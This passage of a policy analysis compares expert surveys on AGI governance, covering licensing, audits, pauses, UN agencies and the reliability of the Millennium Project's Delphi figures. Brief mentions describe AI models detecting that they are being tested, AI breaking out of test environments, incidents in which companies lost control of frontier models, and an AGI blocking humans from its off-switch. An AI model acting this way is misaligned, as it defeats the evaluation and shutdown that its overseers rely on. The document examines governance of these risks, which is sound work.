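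The United States and China have nevertheless made a narrow deal on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation lists it alongside coalitions of like-minded countries and the slower UN processes. The retired OECD official in Phase 1 had recommended an agreement between the two countries as a step towards a worldwide one. A deal on incidents is a very modest version of that step, but it does not require either government to let an outsider inspect its developers.

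### Licensing laws through parliaments

In his May 2026 slides, Glenn also suggested a route to licensing that doesn't depend on the Security Council. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of national parliaments, would form a committee with AGI experts to write a generic law establishing a national licensing system for developing and using AGI. Each parliament could then adapt the law.

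This would put the national level of the survey's two-level design in place without waiting for the UN level. If many countries adopted similar laws, a developer would gain less by moving to a lenient one, and a future UN agency would have similar procedures to certify. The drafters could use the Real-Time Delphi as a list of conditions and objections to them. They would still have to write a definition of AGI that courts could apply, and Glenn's definition has changed several times.

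Parliaments wouldn't have to pass the model law, and they could weaken it as they adapted it. A more serious problem is that the US Congress doesn't belong to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. American developers would come under such a law only if Congress or a state copied it, or if they wanted to sell AGI in countries that had passed it. A group of countries with large markets could put pressure on developers this way, but not on one that kept its AGI for its own use.

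In his 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn says that 70 parliamentary delegations and the Union agreed in September 2023 to cooperate on AGI regulations. He doesn't name the delegations or quote what they agreed to. More than two and a half years after September 2023, the drafting committee had still only been suggested. In the slides, Glenn wanted licensing laws under way and an international agency within three years, which would mean by 2028.

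### Did the experts influence governments?

The Advisory Body has the best claim to have influenced governments. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. Governments promised both that month in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. The final report came too late to have shaped much of the Compact, which governments had been negotiating for months, but the Advisory Body had published an interim report in December 2023, so negotiators had plenty of time to consider its ideas.

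Glenn's panel can't be credited with the same institutions, because governments had promised them eight months before it reported. The panel also described its observatory as support for the coming Scientific Panel. Glenn's 2025 slides mention that the OECD announced indicators of progress towards AGI on 3 June 2025, which seems to fit the observatory's role. But The Millennium Project had announced the panel's report only six days earlier, which is too little time to design such indicators.

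The effects that can be traced to the panel are much smaller. Its supporters held briefings at UN side events and translated the report into several languages. The former presidents discussed the report, along with UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General, at a dinner for the new Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock.

Bengio took part in Phase 1 and sat on Glenn's panel, but he probably brought the idea for his Council speech to the consultations rather than getting it from them. He was already comparing AI with medicines, transport and nuclear power in Phase 1, three years before he made the same comparison to the Council. The consultations may still have helped by putting him in touch with diplomats.

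The July break-in probably did more than any of the panels to get loss of control onto the Council's agenda. The Scientific Panel published its brief on the incident two days before the meeting, and the head of the attacked company spoke there. France's interest predated the break-in, though. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that France had joined Slovenia, Denmark and Greece in a statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025.

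A government proposal would be better evidence of influence if it contained something distinctive from Glenn's work, such as a separate legal category for AGI or a convention with one section for narrow AI and one for AGI. The governments at the Security Council talked about AI in general or about frontier models. Even Guterres's request in November for a multilateral framework by 2027, the most ambitious official proposal so far, was about the risks of AI as a whole.

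## Do other surveys of experts reach the same conclusions?

Most researchers who survey experts ask about AI in general or about the most advanced models. Like most governments, they don't treat AGI as a separate category. Their results can still show whether the Millennium Project's participants were unusual in giving many more top ratings to safety checks on developers than to licensing itself.

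### What should AGI developers do?

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do to reduce risk. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, ran the survey in spring 2023, about six months before the Real-Time Delphi opened. They invited 92 experts and 51 replied. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Respondents saw 50 statements, 20 of them optional, and answered once without seeing anyone else's views.

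On average, 85% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, and fewer than 5% disagreed. For seven statements, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. These covered risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, external "red teams" that attack a model to find its weaknesses, restrictions on use, monitoring after release, and internal review of research before publication.

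The statements were abstract, which the researchers suspect raised agreement. For example, the statement on audits said only that companies should commission them before deploying powerful models. A company could claim to have complied whether it hired a friendly auditor and ignored the findings or let its auditor block a release.

The table compares audits and pauses with the two measures closest to government approval and the four other statements with the lowest average scores. The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know.

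| What companies should do | Strongly agree | Agree in total | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits before release | 84% | 98% | 2% |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 75% | 92% | 4% |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 37% | 78% | 10% |
| Notify a state body before release | 25% | 73% | 10% |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 22% | 56% | 6% |
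| Let rival companies' researchers examine a model before release | 18% | 59% | 15% |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 22% | 57% | 16% |
| Notify rival companies before release | 11% | 42% | 13% |

None of the 50 statements mentioned a licence or government approval. Registration and notification only require a company to tell the government what it is doing, yet both scored well below audits. The researchers thought respondents might have been unsure which state body would be appropriate, because the statement on registration didn't name one.

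The result for registration also helps to interpret the Real-Time Delphi, where 39% of the ratings for national licensing were 9 or 10 out of 10. Those scores cover roughly the top fifth of the scale, as "strongly agree" does on a five-point scale. Only 37% strongly agreed with registration, but another 41% agreed somewhat and few people objected. Licensing could have had similarly broad but lukewarm support, though the registration result doesn't prove this, because a licence is a much heavier requirement.

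Company employees were the least supportive of notifying the state, rating it 0.5 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society. They were also less supportive of pausing development when a model proved dangerous (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else), but more supportive of letting rivals examine their models. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people in each group.

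Schuett and colleagues reported a significant difference in overall support, with an average of 1.54 among company employees and 1.16 among academics. However, the gap doesn't appear in their table of results by sector, where the averages for the 50 statements come to about 1.4 for both groups, so it would be unwise to conclude from this survey that people inside the companies want stricter practices than people outside them.

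In 2023, the researchers found no public evidence that the companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Companies adopted some of the popular measures soon afterwards. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, including promises to use external red teams and share information about risks. In 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to write safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and OpenAI let outsiders test its o1 model before release.

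Leading developers agreed to hire external safety auditors only in late 2026, more than three years after nearly everyone in the survey had called for audits. By then, the voluntary federal review in the United States already included early access for the government, which resembles one of the less popular measures of 2023. Experts' support for a measure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly companies will adopt it.

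### Would these measures work?

An expert can want audits without expecting them to achieve much. In August 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. Of the 303 people they contacted, 76 completed the survey.

Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of the experts agreed that outside audits before release would be effective. The range was 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents and 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release. They were less sure about red lines set by a third party that would force a company to halt development or deployment immediately; between 51% and 78% expected these to work.

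These figures are optimistic by design, because the researchers told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Participants in the Real-Time Delphi were not told to assume this, and many of their objections were about enforcement. Several of the 76 experts also pointed out that the measures depended on major conditions that might not be met.

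Uuk and colleagues also warn that the survey didn't ask about costs, so an expert who thinks a measure would work may not want governments to adopt it. Only 8% of participants came from industry, where people would know most about those costs.

At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, but the written comments were more cautious. Some experts doubted that anyone could assess a model's risks before training it, because nobody can reliably forecast what it will be able to do. An authority that had to license a system before it was trained could therefore judge little beyond the developer's facilities, staff and plans.

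### Who should deal with the risks?

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about harm and responsibility rather than particular rules. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each rated only risks within their own expertise, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts placed the greatest responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Both groups typically had a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5. The most vulnerable groups were AI users and the public affected by AI, but the experts thought the affected public had little responsibility for solving the problem. One expert compared this with social media, where individuals spread false information but platforms are the best place to intervene.

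Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and medicine have the same division between those who create a risk and those who bear it. There, compulsory standards and liability give manufacturers a reason to protect other people. The comparison supports holding AI developers accountable, but not necessarily through a licence. Governments could also use liability law or compulsory insurance.

The responsibility scores also combine judgments about who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose failure to act would allow the harm. An expert might give governments a 5 because they have a duty to protect the public, yet doubt that they have the skills to do so.

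Companies that supply computing power and data received comparatively low responsibility scores. These scores don't necessarily undermine proposals to control AI through chips and data centres, because a supplier can be a useful point of control without being the main source of blame. An electricity company, for example, can cut off a data centre's power even though it isn't responsible for what the data centre does.

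### The 10% figures

The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Their average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power.

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The worst American hurricanes have passed the financial threshold while killing far fewer than a million people, so the 12% chance of catastrophe covers more than mass death.

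In a second scenario, companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Five risks still had an average above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- concentration of power (11%)

All 24 remained above 5%. The chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell furthest below the 10% level, from about 17% to 7%.

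Licence conditions like those in the Real-Time Delphi mainly help against the first two risks on this list. A perfectly safe and obedient AGI could still put millions of people out of work or make its owner extremely powerful. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the remaining danger to the structure of markets, and suggest that competition policy and labour protections would reduce it more than a developer's safety team could.

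The 18 risks overlap and may occur together, so combining the estimates would not give a reliable probability of at least one catastrophe. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The average for false information, for example, was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

The description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not an estimate of what licensing, or any other specific policy, would achieve.

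### What European experts want and what they expect

The Policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues had only 29 participants, but its separate ratings for desirability and probability showed a wide gap between what participants wanted and what they expected. In the first round, 86% said it would be desirable to have robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies such as the UN, but only 28% thought it likely.

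The gap was similar for limits on AI development. Some 48% wanted governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons within the next few years, but 9% expected this to happen. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the following ten years.

The Real-Time Delphi didn't ask how likely governments were to adopt its models of global governance, so someone who thought a UN agency would work well but would never exist could have rated it highly. The European results suggest that such people may be common, and that high ratings for an international agency shouldn't be taken as a sign that governments will create one.

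In the second round, 18 people rated six ways to keep the EU's AI Act effective as technology changes. Fifteen thought it important to give the EU's AI Office and national authorities enough resources to enforce the law, and 11 said the same about a technology-neutral definition of AI. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, came last with nine.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that enforcement matters more than technical details or legal scope. The numbers alone only modestly support this, because the difference between enforcement and the neutral definition is four people and nobody had to choose between them. The comments strengthen the case, since several participants complained about weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, whose wording is already technology-neutral.

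Wording may matter more for AGI because people still disagree about what the term covers. But a precise definition is of little use to an authority that can't afford to hire people who understand the systems.

Most participants (80%) disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. One said that companies had promised the UK early access to models for testing and then failed to provide it. Opinion on regulating chips and computing power was more divided, with 58% in favour. The panel had only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second, so its results are weak evidence of what AI companies would accept.

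### Pauses and red lines

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This goes well beyond the 2023 statement on pauses, which applied only if a company found dangerous capabilities in its own model. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and the majority would include both a researcher who wants three more months of testing before each release and one who wants a ban.

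In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown now. A petition can't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, but this one does show that a large number of people inside the companies want governments involved.

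*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) looks more closely at why experts disagree about such limits. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The Millennium Project raised a similar concern about AGI that edits its own code.

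The interviewees were divided on red lines, which the researchers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger. A limit on "autonomous self-improvement" is more closely related to the danger but much harder to measure. Timing is also difficult, because a limit could apply too early and block useful work, or apply too late to achieve anything.

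Almost all of them favoured transparency, including compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Governments can require these reports without knowing in advance where the danger begins. But the reports only help if somebody can act on them, and governments would then still have to decide how much automation is too dangerous.

Twenty interviewees had a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only four expected a public release. A licence that developers need only before selling an AGI would not cover models kept for internal use. In the 2023 survey, 78% agreed that companies should treat internal use much like external release, but only 28% agreed strongly.

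*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found a similar preference for safeguards over bans, though on the narrower subject of AI that might have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI researchers rated a government ban on such systems −0.9 on average, and rated safeguards by developers now 0.8. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but that is compatible with almost any view on pauses.

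People who work on security and foreign policy are also worried. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals in 2026. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds that 47% of respondents had worked in the US defence department, so they had no obvious bias towards slowing down. They answered before the year's incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

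In July 2026, CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The European panel was similarly pessimistic two years earlier. The CFR results are equally discouraging for national licensing and for a UN agency.

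### Comparing the panels

The table shows the main results alongside those of the Real-Time Delphi. The percentages measure different things, so ranking them would be a mistake.

| Panel | Checks on developers | Government control | International governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Delphi, 2023 | 57% gave a top rating to proof of safety in an initial audit | 39% gave a top rating to national licensing | 46% expected a UN agency that shares functions to be effective |
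| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 98% wanted outside audits | 78% wanted registration of large training runs | Not asked |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 62–87% expected outside audits to reduce risk | 51–78% expected red lines set by a third party to reduce risk | Not asked |
| Ojanen and colleagues, 2024 | 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation | 48% wanted severe restrictions on larger models | 86% wanted robust global governance and 28% expected it |
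| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Developers highly responsible for most risks | Governments highly responsible for most risks | Not asked |

The panels agree most clearly that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own systems. In 2023, company employees, whose own companies could be audited, supported outside audits about as strongly as academics did (average scores of 1.80 and 1.82).

However, the surveys are not fully independent. Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 survey, and Noemi Dreksler worked on both. Stuart Russell, who contributed to Phase 1 and sat on the Council of Presidents panel, also answered the 2023 survey. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are named as contributors to both that survey and the Delphi on AI risks. Because the field is small and the same people and proposals recur, the five surveys provide less confirmation than surveys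 of five separate groups would.

The 98% for audits in 2023 and the 57% in the Real-Time Delphi were responses to different requirements, so the gap doesn't mean that experts disagreed. The 2023 statement asked companies to commission an audit, whereas the Millennium Project's condition required them to prove in one that their system was safe, which a company could easily fail to do.

Support seems to weaken as the power to stop a project moves away from the developer. In 2023, 92% of respondents wanted companies to pause if dangerous capabilities appeared, but the statement left that decision to the company. The red lines in the 2024 survey came from a third party and had less support, and the researchers interviewed in 2025 were split over limits that might involve the government. This pattern is tentative because different people answered different questions each time. It still suggests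 that advocates of licensing can't treat the very high support for audits as support for a regulator that can refuse permission.

The two panels disagreed about the UN. The European panel rated cooperation through the UN much lower than work on technical standards or other international agreements, mainly because it doubted the UN's speed and effectiveness. In the Real-Time Delphi, a UN-led system ranked second among the five models. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because the Millennium Project asked about a new agency, while the Europeans rated the UN as a forum. Some of the Europeans also thought a new intergovernmental organisation for AI might be necessary.

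The panels also disagree about which dangers matter most. Asked to choose up to three risks to democratic societies, 55% of the Europeans chose the concentration of power in AI companies and only 23% chose the safety and security of advanced systems. Someone with these priorities might want a licensing authority to examine a developer's market power before checking whether its systems can be switched off. The Millennium Project's licence conditions don't cover market power.

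Chinese experts are largely missing from these comparisons. In the Delphi on AI risks, 79% of participants came from Europe or North America. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying experts in the United States and China on the risks of AI and how best to address them, but expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, impossible or years away. If that is right, Chinese experts may see much less need for special rules on AGI, even if they support the same audits.

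## How far can the results be trusted?

Comparing panels is useful only if each panel's figures are sound. The Real-Time Delphi deserves the closest check because it is the only one of these surveys with detailed questions about licensing and overseeing AGI.

### Who answered the Real-Time Delphi?

The Millennium Project reports that 338 people signed in, that 229 gave at least one answer and that 113 gave none. But the last two figures add up to 342, four more than the number who signed in. The project doesn't explain the difference, though it is too small to change any result.

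The number of countries also changed, from 65 in the 2024 report to 47 in Glenn's November 2025 article for the Club of Rome. The article gives no reason, but the list of participants at the end of the 2024 report may explain the change, because its more than 210 names come from exactly 47 countries. The figure of 65 includes the countries of everyone who signed in, even people who only read the questions. Both figures are therefore probably right, but 47 describes the panel better.

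The list also shows the effect of recruiting through the project's own local groups and contacts. Bulgaria has 12 people on it, more than Britain and India together, and five people work for the same Spanish company. Nobody on the list names OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer. Only about 3% of participants came from Africa. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men, which is fairly normal for the field. Saeri and colleagues had 68% men and mention surveys with 90%.

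Six people on the list, including Glenn, give The Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation. Six answers out of about 180 rarely change a result, but the mixed body with narrow AIs won its majority by a single vote, and it was based on the model Glenn had earlier called perhaps the most effective. The project could have avoided doubt about its own people's influence by leaving them out of the count.

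A bigger gap in the report is that the project published the number of people behind each percentage for the five governance models but not for the 41 requirements. Of the 2,109 answers it counted, including comments, 920 were about the five models, which leaves 1,189 for the requirements and the comments.

If every rating counts as one answer, an average of at most 29 people rated each requirement. If a set of seven requirements counts as one answer, the number could be close to 200. The larger number is more plausible because two requirements in the same set scored 57% and 56%, and 29 people rating both could not produce shares that close together. Even in a random sample, a share of 57% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 29 people and about 7 with 180.

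Other Delphi surveys on AI give readers more to work with.

| | Real-Time Delphi | Ojanen and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Not reported | 203 | 826 through two of four channels |
| Who could take part | No minimum reported | People with expertise in digital and AI policy | People with two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions |
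| Answers per item | Reported only for the five models | 18–22 | 34–163 per risk |
| Funder | Not named | European Union | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Published results | Totals and edited comments | Totals and selected comments | Full data |

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people to take their survey, and only 20% completed it. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Reporting the response rate doesn't remove any such bias, but it lets readers allow for it.

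### Ratings without a price

Most of the 41 requirements are things almost anyone would want if there were no drawbacks. Examples include an agile agency, experts among its managers and secure premises for developers. No item mentioned money, delays or lost privacy, and respondents never had to choose between requirements. A high rating therefore shows that respondents liked an idea, but not what they would give up for it.

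In the survey, 31% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to an item labelled only "Others". That is a larger share than three actual proposals received, including real-time audit through embedded software. Some respondents may have had their own idea in mind, but they can't all have meant the same one. So a 9 or 10 from around 30% of respondents is weak evidence of support for any specific proposal.

Survey results can change when experts have to choose between priorities. In the European survey by Ojanen and colleagues, most experts considered new forms of citizen participation desirable, and several praised the idea in their comments. But citizen participation came last when they ranked priorities for AI governance. The researchers suspect it ranked low because experts doubted it was feasible. Without the ranking, the survey would have made citizen participation look like a priority.

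The Millennium Project could have given each respondent 100 points to divide among the requirements. Someone who wanted both continuous audit and unscheduled inspections would then have had to decide which mattered more. It would also help to ask respondents whether a requirement is worth the extra computing it would roughly take. For continuous audit, the figure could be 20%, which is about what OpenAI's new monitoring adds.

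The results are also harder to interpret because respondents used the scale differently. An 8 from someone sceptical of the UN looks the same as an 8 from someone who found the idea mediocre.

The list also left out some policies that Phase 1 respondents had raised, including a long moratorium and no regulation at all, so the percentages can't show how many participants favoured either.

### What the summary left out

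The 2024 report opens with an executive summary of recommendations for decision-makers and advisers. The summary doesn't give the ratings for individual requirements, and it includes some lower-rated requirements while leaving out some higher-rated ones.

| Requirement | Top-rating share | Among the recommendations? |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI can't disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% | No |
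| Humans and an automatic mechanism can turn it off if it breaks operating rules | 70% | No |
| The developer proves that automatic shutdown works | 65% | No |
| Embedded software connects it to government systems for real-time audit | 29% | Yes |
| It has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% | Yes |
| The UN agency learns from how weapons treaties verify compliance | 28% | Yes |

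The summary omits the survey's most popular requirement, an off-switch, but includes the three least popular. Its nearest recommendation is that an AGI should not be able to operate its own power switch or another AGI's. An AGI could follow this rule and still stop a person from reaching the switch. The omission looks like an editing mistake, since the organisers had no obvious reason to hide support for an off-switch. Even so, a legislator who read only the summary would not learn about the requirement that experts rated highest.

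Fewer than half of respondents gave a top rating to 19 of the 41 requirements, and the summary also recommends most of these. This is partly defensible because the project introduces the list as potential regulations that "should be considered", but the individual items are worded much more firmly. Developers are told to "connect the AGI and national governance systems" for real-time auditing, while the UN is only asked to "consider" putting UN software inside every AGI, a requirement that scored slightly higher.

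Some recommendations also differ from what respondents rated. Respondents rated compliance with a UN convention on AGI, but the recommendation refers to a convention on AI. They also rated human supervision of both self-improvement and self-replication, but the summary requires supervision only for self-replication and recommends "guidelines" for self-improvement. This second change may be sensible, but it weakens control over one of the abilities that set AGI apart.

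The summary also claims that most of the panel wanted governance to be both global and national, with companies, academics and civil society taking part in every element of it. The survey had no question about this. The closest question was about the mixed body, which half of respondents expected to be effective. Survey organisers should say which conclusions are their own.

### Funders and overlapping roles

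The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute paid for Phase 1, according to The Millennium Project. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, both of the institute, were among the 55 leaders whose views the project collected.

There is little sign that this money silenced anyone, since the Phase 1 report includes strong objections to regulation from David Kelley and Pedro Domingos. A funder could more easily affect which people the organisers approach and which questions they ask, so it would help to know whether either funder saw the lists of names and questions in advance. Saeri and colleagues give this kind of detail, reporting that their funder, an Australian bank, reviewed the design but did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Even so, the bank had an interest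 in the subject, because the experts judged finance to be one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI.

The overlap between people is a bigger problem than the funding. Glenn led both the study and the Council of Presidents panel, proposed several of the governance models, and answered the survey that rated them. His Club of Rome article draws on that panel's report, *State of the Future 20.0* and his 2025 book, all of which he chaired, led or wrote. A reader who found the same recommendation in all three might count three sources where there is mainly one. At least five of the 55 leaders, including Stuart Russell, also took part in the Real-Time Delphi, where they could rate requirements based on their own earlier answers.

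Respondents can also have an interest in a particular answer. In the second round of the European survey, five of the 19 respondents worked for the European Commission or Parliament, and the top option was more resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. But 15 of the 18 people who answered called these resources important, so at least ten of those who agreed worked elsewhere.

The UN Scientific Panel also has possible conflicts of interest. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company. The General Assembly let the panel write its own rules of procedure, whereas member states decide the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create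 a conflict, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

Disclosures to the UN help outsiders only if they are published. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report contained no declarations from individual members. It named the funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but didn't state how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues add that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

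They would like the panel to publish each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and to have a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. They also disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the panel.

Excluding everyone from industry would remove the conflict of interest but also much of the knowledge, since companies know most about their unreleased models. Having members publicly disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that affect their employers seems a better compromise.

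### Does feedback make experts more accurate?

Participants in a Delphi survey can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Researchers can tell whether feedback improved accuracy only if they know what participants thought before and after it, and can eventually check those views against a right answer.

The Real-Time Delphi meets neither condition. The project published only the final ratings, so nobody can tell how many participants came back or changed their minds. And no future event will show whether respondents were right to want ethicists in the management of a UN agency. Calling the survey a Delphi therefore gives little extra reason to trust its percentages.

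The European survey did include forecasts that can be checked against events. Few of its experts expected governments to severely restrict larger AI models, and Ojanen and colleagues later counted the absence of such restrictions as support for the panel's judgement. The closest any government has come is the US export-control order of June 2026, which applied only to Anthropic. But the experts made this forecast in the first round, before receiving any feedback, so it is evidence of their judgement and not of the method.

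Even well-informed experts may be poor at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart. Relying on specialists is reasonable for ranking the risks, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a particular risk has a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

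Experts on AI also don't necessarily understand institutions. An engineer may be able to judge whether a shutdown mechanism works, but a diplomat is more likely to know whether governments would let UN inspectors test it. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that most members of the Scientific Panel are unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure. United Nations University (2025) recommends that such panels draw on social science, local knowledge and the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest.

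The Millennium Project recruited lawyers, diplomats and social scientists alongside AGI experts, which was a strength, but it combined all their answers into one percentage. If most of the international lawyers expected a UN agency to fail and most of the engineers expected it to work, the lawyers' view should count for more on that question, but the published results don't show whether the two groups disagreed.

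Expertise of any kind can settle only some of the disagreements. Saeri and colleagues distinguish between who is vulnerable to a risk, which better evidence could answer, and who should be responsible for it, which depends largely on values. Experts can judge whether inspectors could detect a hidden data centre, but whether a country should give up some control over its companies to make everyone safer is a political choice, and an AI researcher's answer to it deserves no more weight than anyone else's.

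### The case for an unrepresentative panel

Defenders can fairly reply that these exercises were never opinion polls, and that a good idea is useful even if only one person has it. For example, a single participant suggested switching off parts of an AGI instead of the whole system. A random sample of a thousand experts might have missed that idea.

On this view, it also matters less that the organisers recruited through their own contacts, as long as those contacts disagreed with one another. They clearly did, since the comments include calls for a worldwide agency with sanctions, for private competition instead of public regulation, and for treating AGIs as people with whom humans should negotiate. The project also argues that even those who signed in without answering may have learned something from the list of possible rules.

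This is a good defence of the comments and the Phase 1 answers, but not of the percentages. The Millennium Project ranked its requirements and models by percentage, and such a ranking is useful only if the percentages apply beyond the people who happened to answer. Ojanen and colleagues also reported percentages, but they were more consistent. They said that written answers had revealed distinctions that the scores hid, and warned that their results might not apply outside the EU or to the general public.

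A collection of options also has to be reasonably complete. Phase 1 did better than Phase 2 here, because its open questions let people propose a moratorium, chips that run only certified code, or no regulation at all. Anyone drafting a law would learn more from the two sets of comments than from the percentages of top ratings.

### What has AI progress overtaken?

Participants answered the Real-Time Delphi in the last weeks of 2023, when GPT-4 was less than a year old. Some of their answers concern values or power and still apply, because advances in AI don't change whether a country trusts the UN or whether it makes sense to exempt armies from licensing. Other answers depended on facts that have since changed.

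Now that OpenAI's president calls a frontier model AGI, respondents who wanted separate rules for narrow AI and AGI might draw the line between them elsewhere, or stop trying to draw one.

Now that models more often detect that they are being tested, a good result in an initial audit before release is less reassuring than it would have been in 2023. This strengthens the case for checks during use, which respondents liked less.

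One participant wrote that there was "no way to enforce any licensing". The order against Anthropic showed that a government can stop a company that runs its models on its own servers and obeys the law. The participant's doubt still applies to secret projects and to models that anyone can download.

In 2023, AI breaking out of its test environment was still mostly hypothetical. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, respondents might rate monitoring and inspections higher, or conclude that companies need better security before anyone tries to license AGI.

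The old answers don't show which way opinion has moved since. The Millennium Project could find out fairly cheaply, and learn which views had changed with the evidence, by surveying the same people again on the same 41 requirements. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its panel repeatedly. The new survey could also cover costs and the policies missing from the first one.

### A checklist for judging a consultation

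1. **Whom did the organisers invite, and how many replied?** If they recruited through their own network, look for people who disagree with them.
2. **How many people answered each question?** A percentage without this number could rest on 200 people or on 20.
3. **Did anyone have to choose?** Ratings of desirable things mean more if respondents had to rank them, pay for them or give something up.
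4. **Did the survey separate what people want from what they expect?** A popular policy may be one that hardly anyone thinks governments will adopt.
5. **Which policies were missing?** Check for a ban, for no new rules and for better use of existing law.
6. **Do the recommendations match the answers?** Compare the summary with the five highest and five lowest results.
7. **Who paid, and what could they change?** The names of funders are a start, but amounts, conditions and members' own interests matter too.
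8. **Do the same people appear elsewhere?** Two reports with the same chair are not independent confirmation.
9. **Do the respondents know about this particular question?** Look for separate results for engineers, lawyers and officials.
10. **When did they answer?** For each finding, ask whether it depends on what AI could do at the time.
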